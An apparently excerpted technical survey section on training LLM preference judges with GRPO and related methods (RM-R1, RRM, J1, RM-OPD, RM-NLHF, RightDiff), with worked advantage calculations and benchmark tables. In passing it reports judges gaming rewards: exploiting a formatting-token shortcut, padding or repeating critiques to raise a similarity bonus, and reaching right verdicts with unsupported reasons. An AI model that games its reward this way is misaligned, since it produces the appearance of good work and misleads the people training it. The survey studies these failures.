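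The idea came from work on mathematics, where DeepSeek showed in early 2025 with its R1 model that a language model can learn to reason at length when it is rewarded mainly for correct final answers. A judge can be trained the same way because the question of which response an annotator preferred has a correct answer, the label, even when the task itself, such as comforting a friend, has none. The preference dataset supplies the labels, so training needs no examples of reasoning.

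Chen and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(j)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(r_\theta \,\|\, r_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $j$ is the judge's text and $R(j)$ its reward. The second term is a penalty for moving away from $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a copy of the judge from before this stage. They set $\beta$ to 0.001, so the penalty is light.

### One step with eight judgements

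Most of these judges learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. The judge writes several judgements on the same pair, and GRPO compares each one's reward with the group's average.

Take responses A and B to the wine-stain question, with the label A. The judge writes eight judgements. Six end in A, perhaps because they notice the warning about the dryer, and two end in B, perhaps because they praise its brevity. If a match earns 1 and a mismatch 0, the average reward is $\mu = 6/8 = 0.75$ and the standard deviation is

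$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{6\,(1-0.75)^2 + 2\,(0-0.75)^2}{8}} = 0.433.$$

GRPO converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

which is $0.25/0.433 = +0.58$ for each right judgement and $-0.75/0.433 = -1.73$ for each wrong one. Training makes the text of a judgement more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Each wrong judgement has three times the weight of a right one, but there are three times as many right ones, so the total weight on each side is about 3.46. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) proves that the two totals are equal in every group with mixed results. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that in a group with $n^+$ right and $n^-$ wrong judgements, each right one has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$. Each wrong one has an advantage of $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$.

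Some teams give a wrong verdict −1 instead of 0. This looks harsher but changes nothing. The new reward is $2R_i - 1$, its average is $2\mu - 1$ and its standard deviation is $2\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(2R_i - 1) - (2\mu - 1)}{2\sigma} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

In the example, the average becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, and the advantages are again $0.5/0.866 = +0.58$ and $-1.5/0.866 = -1.73$.

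Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ in judgement $i$ under the current judge, divided by its probability when the judge wrote it. Each token then contributes

$$L_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_i \,\min(\rho_{i,t},\; 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_i > 0, \\ \hat{A}_i \,\max(\rho_{i,t},\; 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_i < 0. \end{cases}$$

GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of each judgement and then over the group, subtracts the penalty, and maximises the result. The bounds $1+\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$ limit how far one batch can move the judge. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the term for a token in a right judgement has zero gradient once the token's probability rises above 1.2 times its original value, and the term for a token in a wrong judgement has zero gradient once the probability falls below 0.8 times its original value.

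Every token in a judgement has the same advantage, because the reward depends only on the verdict. This is a bigger problem for judging than for mathematics. A muddled calculation rarely lands on the right number, but a muddled comparison of two responses picks the right one about half the time, and its muddle then earns +0.58 too. (Wang and colleagues study critiques that don't support their verdicts, a problem the next section takes up.)

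An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and uses that prediction in place of GRPO's group average. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, trained the same Llama 3 judge with both algorithms, and it scored 84.1% on RewardBench with GRPO and 73.2% with PPO. They also tried a Qwen model, but its PPO scores are identical to those of a different method elsewhere in the paper, which looks like a copying error.

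### Which pairs teach the judge anything

If all eight judgements are right, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. The advantage is then zero divided by zero, which *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) treats as undefined. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. Either way, the pair contributes nothing to training, and the same is true if all eight judgements are wrong. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains.

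As training succeeds, more groups become unanimous. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that most advantages shrink towards zero as accuracy rises, while the few remaining failures get large negative advantages. For example, when seven of the eight judgements in a group are right, each right judgement gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

Reinforcement learning weights labels differently from training on the letter. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge's verdict matches the label. With respect to the log-odds of that verdict, the gradient for training on the letter is $1-p$, as in the Bradley–Terry model, while the gradient of the expected reward is $p(1-p)$. GRPO divides the latter by the reward's standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which leaves $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when groups are large.

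| Probability that the verdict matches the label | Push when training on the letter | Push under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

GRPO changes the judge most on pairs where its own verdicts are split, and very little on pairs where it confidently contradicts the label. If each verdict has a 0.01 probability of matching the label, about 92% of groups of eight contain no match. This helps protect the judge's confident correct verdicts from wrong labels, but also makes confident mistakes hard to correct.

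Results from Huang and colleagues are consistent with this. They sorted a dataset into four groups by label quality and trained judges on each. On the two better groups, a Bradley–Terry model matched or beat their reasoning judge. On the two worse groups, its accuracy fell sharply, even below random guessing, while the reasoning judge held fairly steady. The reasoning judge may also have held steady simply because it kept more of what the language model had learned before this training.

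GRPO makes the judge's confidence estimates less reliable, however. Suppose 10% of the labels on some kind of pair are wrong. Training on the letter settles at a probability of 90% for the majority verdict. Under GRPO, the net push toward that verdict is $(0.9 - 0.1)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the judge's probability of giving it, and this stays positive until the judge always does. Always giving the majority verdict maximizes the expected reward, but 32 votes out of 32 then no longer imply that nearly all annotators would agree.

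### Starting from example judgements

The method does not require example reasoning, but Chen and colleagues thought that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone would seldom find good criteria for judging a chat response. They therefore first trained RM-R1 to imitate about 8,700 example judgements. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these, but about a quarter reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat prompts. For each of those, OpenAI's o3 received the failed judgement and the correct answer and wrote a new judgement. They then trained RM-R1 by reinforcement learning on about 64,000 other pairs, with seven judgements per pair.

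RM-R1 is instructed to classify each prompt as chat or reasoning before judging the responses. For a chat prompt, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them and compares the responses on each. For a reasoning prompt, such as mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and checks the responses against its own solution. Zheng and colleagues had already found it useful to have GPT-4 solve the problem first.

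In one example, two responses describe the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The first only lists eleven symptoms, while the second explains seven and recommends seeing a doctor. A judge trained without the examples gave relevance 40% of the weight and preferred the longer list. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% and preferred the second response, on the grounds that some symptoms in the first, such as vision loss, are not typical of the disease. RM-R1's criteria are better, but it applied them less soundly than Chen and colleagues suggest, since eye damage is a well-known complication of sickle-cell disease.

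They also built the method up one part at a time from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| With written criteria | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| With prompts sorted by type | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
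| With example judgements first (RM-R1) | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Reinforcement learning supplied 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, and each later step contributed about 0.6, though Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. The example judgements mainly restored the easy chat score, which reinforcement learning had lowered, but they reduced the reasoning score by a point. They also made training more stable in a test with a 14-billion-parameter model. Training went smoothly with them, but without them it became unstable near the end and reward dropped sharply.

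Training a judge to imitate a few hundred examples before reinforcement learning can help. Huang and colleagues started from 10,000 preference pairs, kept those that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts, and removed near-duplicates and pairs with doubtful labels, which left 707. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for these pairs. Training Llama 3 8B to imitate the examples raised its RewardBench score from 68.8% to 76.5%, and GRPO then raised it to 84.1%. GRPO without the imitation step reached 80.8%.

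*Reward Reasoning Model* describes a judge, RRM, that was trained without example judgements. Its base models were Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, on 800,000 examples according to Chen and colleagues. They also trained a version of RM-R1 from the 32-billion-parameter model in this family, using reinforcement learning alone. It averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, against 81.2% for the version that also learned from 8,700 example judgements. A model that already reasons well about mathematics apparently needs few or no example judgements to learn how to reason about responses.

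### Where the pairs come from

The third of these judges, *J1*, comes from Meta and uses neither example judgements nor human labels.

| | RM-R1 | RRM | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Qwen-2.5-Instruct, or Qwen models trained by DeepSeek to reason | Qwen models trained by DeepSeek to reason | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, both Instruct versions |
| Example judgements | About 8,700 for the Instruct versions | None | None |
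| Pairs for reinforcement learning | About 64,000 for the Instruct versions | About 420,000 | 22,000 |
| Basic reward for a right or wrong verdict | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 | 1 or 0 |

Of RRM's 420,000 pairs, 160,000 came from existing preference datasets. For another 80,000, a small model wrote two responses to each prompt and GPT-4o chose between them. Each of the remaining 180,000 contains a correct and an incorrect solution to a question with a known answer. The 32-billion-parameter version sampled Skywork-Reward, a dataset of 80,000 pairs, five times as often as each of the other three datasets. The 7-billion version left out the pairs built from questions with known answers.

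J1's pairs are all synthetic. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected response is one with a wrong answer. For 17,000 prompts from real users, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer is the rejected response. The wine-stain question might become one about a wool carpet, for example, and a good answer about carpets would be rejected. The label follows from how the pair was made, so nobody has to choose the better response.

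This is inexpensive, and it worked well for some kinds of judgement. The 70-billion-parameter J1 was tested on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part with checkable answers and another with human choices from Chatbot Arena. Training raised accuracy on the checkable part from 65.7% to 72.9%, but on the human choices only from 65.9% to 66.3%. Its training pairs are labelled by whether a response solves the problem or answers the right question, and at this size the model learned almost nothing more from them about which of two reasonable answers people prefer. The 8-billion-parameter version improved by about four points on each part, perhaps because it had more to learn about judging whether a response answers the question.

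Pairs can also contain an unintended shortcut. Chen and colleagues found one in about 30% of the Skywork data, mostly mathematics and code, where the rejected responses always contained a formatting token that the chosen ones lacked. A judge could have earned a perfect reward on these pairs by detecting the token, regardless of the reasoning it generated before its verdict, so the researchers removed them all.

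### What earns the reward

A judge rewarded only for its verdict can still favour one position. If the order is random, a judge that always picks the first response is right half the time. To counter this bias, J1 puts both orders of every pair in the same training batch. It also tests a stricter reward, which is 1 only if the verdict is right in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first response gets no reward. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on the checkable part of PPE.

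| Training | Accuracy in each order | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7%, 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 58.3%, 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, ordinary reward | 59.2%, 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, reward only if both are right | 58.4%, 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

The stricter reward made verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate in any single order. Some of the added consistency was in wrong verdicts, since the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose from about 24% to 27%. J1's main published scores match those of the model trained with the ordinary reward, not the stricter one.

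The developers also compared kinds of reward, again with the 8-billion model. Adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts changed scores on both parts of PPE by at most 0.3 points, raised JudgeBench from 42.0% to 44.9%, and lowered FollowBenchEval, a test of whether responses obey detailed constraints, from 48.3% to 42.0%. They concluded that rewarding only correct verdicts works best. But under GRPO, rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as 1 and −1, so these differences can only reflect chance variation between training runs, unless some judgements received a third value, for example because they contained no readable verdict. FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs, so the 6.3-point drop is only 13 pairs. The comparison is a reason not to read much into gaps of a few points on small benchmarks, including several in this section.

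A reward for correct formatting adds a third possible reward value, so it can change what the judge learns. It made little difference to J1 or RM-R1. Chen and colleagues think their judge had already learned the format from its example judgements. Formatting mattered much more for Huang and colleagues, whose 32-billion-parameter judge fell from 90.5% to 79.4% on RewardBench without a penalty for bad formatting.

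Huang and colleagues also rewarded the judge for predicting how strong a preference was, on a scale of 1 to 3. With a small weight, this raised the 32-billion judge from 89.5% to 90.5% but lowered the 7-billion one from 85.3% to 84.5%. A larger weight brought the 32-billion judge down to 74.8%. (As printed, their formula would pay more for a worse prediction, so the sign is presumably the other way round in their code.)

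RRM has no such scale, and its instructions forbid ties. Every label in its data marks one response as better, so a verdict of "equal" would never be rewarded even if it were allowed, and RRM, like InstructGPT's reward model, cannot learn that two responses are equally good. The ban also forces a choice when neither response is acceptable. In one published example about a programming task, RRM's reasoning includes the observation that neither response gives the expected solution and a reminder that "neither" is not an allowed answer, and RRM then picks the second response.

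### What the reasoning adds

A judge that writes hundreds or thousands of tokens before each verdict should be better than one that answers at once. The RRM paper tests this by training DirectJudge, which uses the same base models, data and input as RRM but gives only a verdict.

| RewardBench | DirectJudge, 32B | RRM, 32B | DirectJudge, 7B | RRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1% | 94.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% |
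| Hard chat | 85.1% | 81.1% | 69.7% | 70.4% |
| Safety | 89.5% | 90.7% | 85.5% | 80.7% |
| Reasoning | 90.9% | 98.3% | 79.5% | 90.0% |
| Overall | 90.4% | 91.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% |

At 32 billion parameters, the overall scores differ by only 0.8 points, but there is a gain of 7.4 points on reasoning and a loss of 4.0 on hard chat. The loss amounts to about 18 of 456 pairs, some of which may be chance. The gain on reasoning is large and appears at both sizes. This pattern makes sense because the judge can use the extra text to work through a proof or trace a program line by line and find the mistake, but it can't calculate which of two friendly replies someone liked better. The paper does not explain how DirectJudge learned to give its verdicts, so part of the difference could come from the training method.

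Reasoning does help predict some preferences, though. On PandaLM Test, where people labelled responses for qualities such as clarity and formality, RRM scored about two points higher than DirectJudge at both sizes. Allowing longer reasoning also improved RewardBench accuracy for RRMs with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with models of 32 billion parameters. Their benchmarks included RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of situation, and RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors and is unaffected by style.

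| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, all the data | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Example judgements, then verdict only | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Example judgements, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |
| Verdict only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Example judgements only, 9,000 pairs | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |

On RewardBench, reasoning again makes almost no difference overall. On RMB it raises the score by seven points, and most of that gain came from training on 9,000 example judgements, before any reinforcement learning. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning helps only in mathematics and code. But Claude and o3 wrote those examples, so the judge may have learned some of their standards for a helpful or harmless answer as well as how to reason. The RRM comparison used no such examples, so it better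 isolates the effect of reasoning.

Whether RM-R1 outperforms scalar models depends on the benchmark. The best scalar model in Chen and colleagues' comparison, with 70 billion parameters, scored 95.1% on RewardBench, well above RM-R1, but 70.9% on RM-Bench. The RM-R1 version trained from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.9% on RM-Bench, including 91.8% on mathematics, where no earlier judge in the comparison exceeded 73.9%.

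Huang and colleagues trained a scalar Bradley–Terry model on the same data as their own judge. On HelpSteer2-Preference, the two scored almost the same when both started from Llama 3 8B, at 83.9% and 84.1%, though the scalar model was far better at the reasoning part, with 91.8% against 77.8%. Starting from Qwen-2.5-7B, the scalar model was far worse, with 61.4% against 80.4%. A model can evidently do well on RewardBench's reasoning pairs without writing an argument. The scalar Llama model may have found some regular difference between the chosen and rejected solutions. The scalar model trained on UltraInteract seems to have done the same, but with the opposite result.

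Reinforcement learning should also be compared with DPO, which is simpler. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, learned from the same synthetic pairs as J1 but used two rounds of DPO. J1 beat it on PPE by 5.7 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.7 points at 70 billion, but EvalPlanner was half a point ahead on RewardBench at 70 billion. Huang and colleagues' offline method, which combines DPO with imitation, came within one or two points of GRPO. Most of the benefit therefore comes from learning from wrong judgements as well as right ones, and generating new judgements at every step, as GRPO does, adds less.

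### Combining several kinds of judgement

By 2026, GRPO on the verdict had become a standard ingredient, and newer work mostly changes other parts of the method. The judge in *Reason Only When Needed* (April 2026) is meant to reason at length only when it is uncertain. If DirectJudge's chat scores are a guide, this should save a lot of text at little loss. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a single model both to solve problems and to judge pairs of its own solutions. Running the code or checking the answer shows which solutions are right, so the supply of labelled pairs grows as training continues.

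*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) trains a judge to reason in two styles, a broad one that covers many aspects of a response and a deep one that examines correctness in detail. The judge first imitates examples that use the broad style for matters of preference and the deep style for matters of correctness. GRPO on the verdict then strengthens this division. The judge had already learned from the examples which style to use, although the paper describes it as finding the best style by itself.

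Training a judge on one subject can make it less accurate on another. *RM-OPD*, published in October 2026, measured this with a 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO on mathematics pairs raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. When the training data also included code and safety pairs, accuracy was 82.2% on safety and 92.6% on mathematics. All the subjects share the same parameters, so an update that helps the judge recognise dangerous requests can make it worse at checking proofs.

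RM-OPD's solution is to train three separate judges with GRPO, for mathematics, code and safety, and then use them as teachers for a single student. The student writes a judgement, and the teacher for that subject reads it and computes how probable it would have found each token. If the student gave token $t$ a probability of $p_t$ and the teacher $q_t$, the training signal for that token is

$$a_t = \log q_t - \log p_t,$$

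with very large values cut off. Suppose the student begins a sentence with "However", to which it gave a probability of 0.2. If the teacher's probability is 0.4, the signal is +0.69 and the word becomes more likely. If the teacher's is 0.05, the signal is −1.39. This technique is called on-policy distillation, because the student learns from its own text instead of copying the teacher's. It replaces GRPO's single number per judgement with one for every token, so a bad step can count against the judge even when the verdict is right. The preference labels play a part only in training the teachers.

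The developers rebalanced the subjects because mathematics judgements are long and made up 63% of the tokens, while safety judgements made up 15%. Without the rebalancing, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. They also showed the teachers, but not the student, a written list of criteria for each subject. The criteria added 1.7 points on average and lengthened the judgements from about 3,500 tokens to 4,400.

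The table gives averages over the relevant subjects for judges built on the same 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

| Judge | RM-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, instructions only | 72.5% | 81.8% | 58.6% |
| RRM | 72.5% | 83.7% | 66.0% |
| RM-R1 | 75.0% | 85.6% | 65.0% |
| GRPO on all three subjects together | 78.7% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| RM-OPD | 81.3% | 91.6% | 73.1% |
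| Three separate teachers | 81.3% | 91.7% | 75.4% |

RM-OPD nearly matches three specialists with one model. It beats GRPO trained on all three subjects by between two and four points, which is the fair comparison because both used the same 74,000 pairs. Ordinary GRPO also beat RM-R1 and RRM by a wide margin, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters at least as much as the new method. RM-OPD also requires training four models instead of one.

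The improvement barely extends to conversation, which none of the teacher models was trained on. On RM-Bench's ordinary chat pairs, RM-OPD scored 61.0%, the untrained base model 59.4% and mixed GRPO 58.1%. On RMB's creative writing pairs, mixed GRPO scored 67.7% and RM-OPD 65.0%.

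## When the verdict and its stated reasons come apart

Suppose a judge prefers response A to response B in the wine-stain example because A sounds friendlier. The verdict is right, but the reason is poor, since A is better because it explains how to remove the stain. Reinforcement learning that rewards the judge for matching the label would still give this judgement the full reward.

### The argument from the two-valued answer

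Wang and colleagues, who call their method RM-NLHF, argued in January 2026 that this is a basic weakness of training on verdicts. Their argument has four steps:

1. A verdict can take only two values, A or B.
2. A judge that merely guesses is therefore right about half the time, whatever reasons it writes.
3. Training on the label rewards every right verdict, regardless of the reasons.
4. Training therefore rewards a good deal of bad reasoning.

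Mathematics largely avoids this, because most problems have many possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share $g$ of problems and is then always right. On the rest it picks one of $k$ possible answers at random. Among its right answers, the share with unsound reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-g)/k}{g + (1-g)/k}.$$

With $g = 0.6$, this is 25% for a two-valued verdict and less than 0.1% for a problem with 1,000 possible answers. Developers who train models on mathematics often remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, or rewrite them so the model has to supply the answer. They can't rewrite a choice between two responses this way.

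These steps show that the reward is noisy, but not that training makes the reasoning worse. Sound reasoning still earns more reward on average than guessing, so a judge should learn to prefer it, only more slowly. Its reasoning would get worse only if a shortcut matched the labels about as often as careful reading does. If a dataset's annotators liked long answers, preferring the longer response could be such a shortcut.

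### How often right verdicts have flawed reasons

To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues tested several models on HelpSteer3, whose annotators had explained their choices in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's critique with the human one. It identified core arguments, which are reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own, and matched those that made the same point about the same response. If an annotator had named a fatal error, only that error counted.

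With $n_h$ core arguments in the human critique, $n_m$ in the model's critique and $t$ matches between them, the similarity is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{n_h + n_m}.$$

Suppose an annotator preferred response A for its method and its warning about the dryer. A judge that cites both reasons and adds A's tone scores $4/5 = 0.8$, while one that cites the method, the tone and the length scores $2/5 = 0.4$. In training, the researchers accept a critique only if it scores above 0.5, and they presumably used the same threshold in this test.

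When a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model reached the right verdict, its critique was flawed 44.2% of the time, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a set of mathematics problems, however, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

The researchers checked this automatic measure on only 49 critiques, which they labelled by hand. Gemini's scores agreed with 45 of the labels, but with so few examples, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. When Gemini judged whether each critique was correct without seeing the human-written critique, it agreed with only 36 of the labels.

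A critique that differs from the human one may also be sound. An annotator might prefer response A for its warning about the dryer, while a judge prefers it for recommending oxygen bleach. A judge can fail even when it finds the annotator's reason. If the human critique names one fatal error, and the judge names that error and two other core arguments, the score is $2/(1+3) = 0.5$, which is just too low to pass.

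*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient measure. Gemini 3 Pro merged the annotators' comments on each HelpSteer3 pair into one reference critique, then checked whether a judge's critique contained the decisive reasons, without penalising any other true reasons. By this measure, 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts had flawed reasons, less than half the earlier figure. The rates depend heavily on what counts as flawed, so comparisons between models on the same measure are more informative than the absolute rates.

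One of these comparisons suggests that a judge's reasons matter even when its verdict is right. The 32-billion-parameter RRM and Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model, had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), but 59.0% of RRM's correct verdicts had flawed reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen's. When Lai and colleagues used each as the judge in training the same policy, the policy kept improving with Qwen but got much worse with RRM. The two judges also differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't enough to establish the cause.

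### Whether training on verdicts makes the reasons worse

Lai and colleagues also trained judges on verdicts alone. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts that had flawed reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. With the 8-billion-parameter version, that share fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, so training on verdicts alone does not always increase it.

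*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a second, clearer decline. The team split the annotators' explanations into separate points and measured the share of those points that a judge also made. Training on verdicts alone lowered this share from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing.

The reasons also became less comparative. The judge praised one response without comparing it to the other in 17.8% of its reasons before training on verdicts, and in 62.0% after. A judge might well write this way if it had already picked a winner and was only defending its choice.

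A model can choose the preferred response for shallow reasons. In one of their examples, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the annotators took to mean characters. The annotators preferred the response that kept to the limit and named the product. OpenAI's o3 chose that response for those two reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose it, but without checking the length, because the heading included "Under 100 Characters" and the response used emoji.

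Wang, Liu and colleagues show that a judge can learn to pick the right response without learning to find the reasons people had for preferring it. They call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its real aims during training, but their results don't imply hidden aims.

### Rewarding the reasons people gave

RM-NLHF adds a bonus for a critique that resembles the human one. For each judgement, a small model, GPT-5 mini, computes the F1 score from the core arguments, and the reward is

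$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid,} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5, \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

In the earlier GRPO example, six of eight verdicts were right and each had an advantage of +0.58. Suppose four of the six have good critiques. With $\lambda = 0.5$, those four get a reward of 1.5, the other two right verdicts get 1, and the two wrong ones get 0, so the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.61. The advantage is then +0.82 for the right verdicts with good critiques and −1.63 for the wrong ones. The right verdicts with poor critiques have an advantage of zero, so training no longer reinforces them. The bonus also makes some unanimous groups useful for training, because eight right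 verdicts can still have critiques of different quality.

Human critiques are expensive, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had them. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained an auxiliary model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. It is a copy of the judge's base model with an output layer that produces a single number. It reads the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique, but no human critique. Each training step then proceeds as follows:

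1. The judge writes eight judgements on each pair in the batch.
2. On pairs with human critiques, GPT-5 mini compares the critiques and the formula gives the rewards.
3. MetaRM trains on these rewards, by minimising its squared error.
4. On the other pairs, a right verdict earns 1 plus whatever bonus MetaRM predicts, and a wrong one earns 0.
5. The judge trains on all the rewards together.

MetaRM has to keep learning because the judge's critiques change during training. In a smaller experiment, half of the HelpSteer3 pairs kept their human critiques and the other half had only labels. A judge built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.5% accuracy over seven benchmarks when training rewarded only the verdict on the label-only pairs, 54.9% with a MetaRM fixed at the start, and 55.5% with a MetaRM that kept learning. For a judge built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages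 were 61.7%, 62.7% and 63.6%.

In the main experiment, removing the bonus lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. The same error inflates the other comparisons. For instance, withholding the bonus from wrong verdicts improved accuracy by 0.6 points, not 2.0.

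Another test measured whether the critiques were useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised responses under instructions to change only what a critique called for. With critiques from the judge trained with the bonus, 87.2% of the revised programs passed a coding test, compared with 82.3% for the judge trained on verdicts alone. On mathematics, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. These results are better evidence of good critiques than a higher similarity score, because the training rewarded similarity.

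Judges also learned to exploit the bonus. An early version rewarded only the share of human arguments that the judge found, and the judge learned to list as many points as it could. The F1 score penalises such lists, but after long training the judge began to repeat the same critique. The researchers then prompted GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first and score any repetitive critique zero.

### Deriving the criteria from the differences

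RightDiff, from November 2026, also controls how the judge reaches its verdict. The judge writes its reasoning in four stages:

1. It lists up to six differences between the responses, with a short quotation from each response, and marks each difference as material or immaterial.
2. It turns the material differences into two to five criteria that a reader could check, without mentioning either response.
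3. It compares the responses on each criterion and gives the result as A, B or a tie.
4. It weighs these results, without simply counting them, and chooses a response.

A difference is material if it affects, for example, correctness, safety or something the prompt requires. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them. Wine-stain responses A and C differ materially in their advice about the dryer, while C's cheerful opening is immaterial. A suitable criterion would be that the method must not set the stain.

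The developers first train the judge to imitate 50,000 examples written by a much larger Qwen model. That model wrote each stage separately, without access to the preference label. To stop it from inventing criteria to suit a response it already favoured, the developers gave it the list of differences but not the full responses when it wrote the criteria. The separation is only partial, because the list contains quotations from both responses. The trained judge also has both full responses in its input at every stage. The developers discarded examples with a wrong verdict or an inaccurate quotation.

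GRPO follows, on 5,000 pairs that the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. The reward multiplies two numbers:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}.$$

The first is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second measures how well the judge's claims match $K$ pieces of reference evidence taken from the larger model's analysis of the pair. Another model gives each match a score $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1, and no claim can match more than one piece of evidence. Only the judge's first $K$ claims count, so any further claims don't raise the score. If there are four pieces of evidence and the matches score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, the reward for a right verdict is 0.56.

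RightDiff is stricter than RM-NLHF, which always gives a right verdict a reward of at least 1. Under RightDiff, a right verdict whose reasons match none of the evidence gets no reward, just like a wrong verdict. This discourages lucky guesses, but it also gives no credit for a good reason that the larger model missed.

*RightDiff* compares several versions of the reward, all with the same 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match the evidence.

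| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, unmatched reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Then verdict and evidence scores added | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% |
| Then multiplied, with no limit on claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% |
| Then multiplied, with repeated matches allowed | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% |
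| Then the full reward | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

The accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the last column, which partly measures what the full reward trains for. Rewarding the verdict alone raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style can mislead a judge, as one would expect if the judge had learned shortcuts. Accuracy with the full reward was 4.3 points higher than with the verdict-only reward on RM-Bench, but only 0.7 points higher on RewardBench. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

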